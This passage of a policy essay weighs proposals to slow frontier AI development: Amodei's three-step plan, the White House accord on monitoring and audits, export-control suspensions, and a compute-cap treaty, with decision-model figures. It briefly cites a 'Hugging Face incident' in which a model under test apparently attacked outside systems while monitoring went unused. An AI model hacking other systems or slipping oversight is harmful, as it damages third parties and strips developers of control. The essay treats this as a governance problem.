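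Amodei made a more detailed proposal that September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
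3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators serve as both a belief remedy and a payoff remedy, because they may find dangers that a company has missed and they let rivals check that it is keeping its side of an agreement. Amodei is also partly worried about misjudgement. He urges every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which is good advice for developers who believe that such accidents happen only at other companies.

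He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time.

In November, Amodei (2026) followed the essay with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a general limit on the pace of progress, and a specific limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As thezvi points out, he does not explain how he would find that out. An overconfident company could make the same promise sincerely and never stop, because it might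 never conclude that safe development was impossible.

#### Who sets the pace?

An agreement between companies can remove the pressure to race without making them care about anyone else. In the decision model, if a binding agreement stops the rival, the developer's threshold falls back to 25%, but society's is still 3.8%. Companies that negotiate only with each other could therefore agree to go ahead with a project that is far too dangerous for everyone else.

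In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives make the danger worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a harsher accusation from China's Global Times, that the plan would use "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

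How much an agreement protects the leading companies' position depends on what it limits. A cap on how much each company may improve its models per year keeps the leaders ahead, while a fixed ceiling on capability that lasts until safety improves lets the others catch up. Leaders who say they want a slowdown for safety would therefore be more credible if they accepted a fixed ceiling. But if the ceiling were later lifted, several equal rivals could be ready to race again, which is dangerous because companies in the model of Armstrong and colleagues cut safety most when the race is close.

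Neither the second nor the third of Amodei's steps has made much progress. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House did take steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI also promised to adopt embedded evaluators. In the same exchange, Musk suggested that research would probably not slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

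### The White House accord and compulsory audits

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four things:

- controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking other systems
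- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator
- a board committee to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories of the four-point AI accord wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). This assumes that the main danger is a company losing track of its own systems. The accord fits the Hugging Face incident quite well, since OpenAI had monitoring software but did not run it on the tests. It is also a partial remedy for hubris, because someone other than the chief executive must hear the warnings. But the directors on the committee still answer mainly to the company, and none of the four measures limits a company that understands the danger and cuts back on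 safety to keep up with a rival.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not include a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company under pressure could therefore look for a lenient auditor. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense.

Illinois's audit law goes further by making outside review a legal duty, so a developer can't quietly drop it when competition intensifies. But audits mainly change what people know. If the law lets a developer carry on after a bad audit, one whose only problem is incentives has little reason to stop, unless the findings frighten its customers or help someone sue it.

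The federal government may still do more. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

### Stopping a project from outside

The American government has already held back AI models without first persuading their developers that the models were too dangerous. By late July 2026, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Such restrictions can work whether a developer is overconfident, greedy or both. But in these cases the government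 restricted access to finished models, and a developer can also cause harm while training or testing a model.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would intervene earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing used to train a model. Members would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one above the upper limit.

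The coalition would check compliance by tracking advanced chips and requiring any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want the halt to cover every country.

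Scher and colleagues propose a ban that does not depend on correcting developers' misjudgement, though Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the same institute, mostly blame that misjudgement for the risk. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators", and that developers who fear a catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem. A ban would address both misjudgement and the collective action problem because it would not rely on a company's estimate of the danger and would bind the company's rivals too.

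Inspectors can count chips without judging whether a system is aligned, which is an advantage if regulators can be overconfident too. But someone still has to set the limit on computing, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous system. They also accept that the halt, which could last for decades, would sacrifice benefits from AI and create some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse the controls.

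They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The agreement could work without the developers' consent, but governments would have to consent, and they may misjudge the danger or want to win the race themselves.

A licensing authority would need less international agreement but more judgement. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, there was a 58% chance that at least one of five companies would go ahead with a harmful project. If they also need permission from a regulator whose judgement is no better than theirs, but whose errors are independent of theirs, the chance falls to about 9%. The same regulator would wrongly block a project as beneficial as this one is harmful 16% of the time.

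The regulator's independence matters more here than its expertise. If it relied entirely on the applicant's evidence and made the same mistakes, it would approve every application, and the chance of the harmful project going ahead would be 58% again. To avoid this, the regulator would need staff who could run their own tests, and it should ask companies that had rejected a similar project why they did so.
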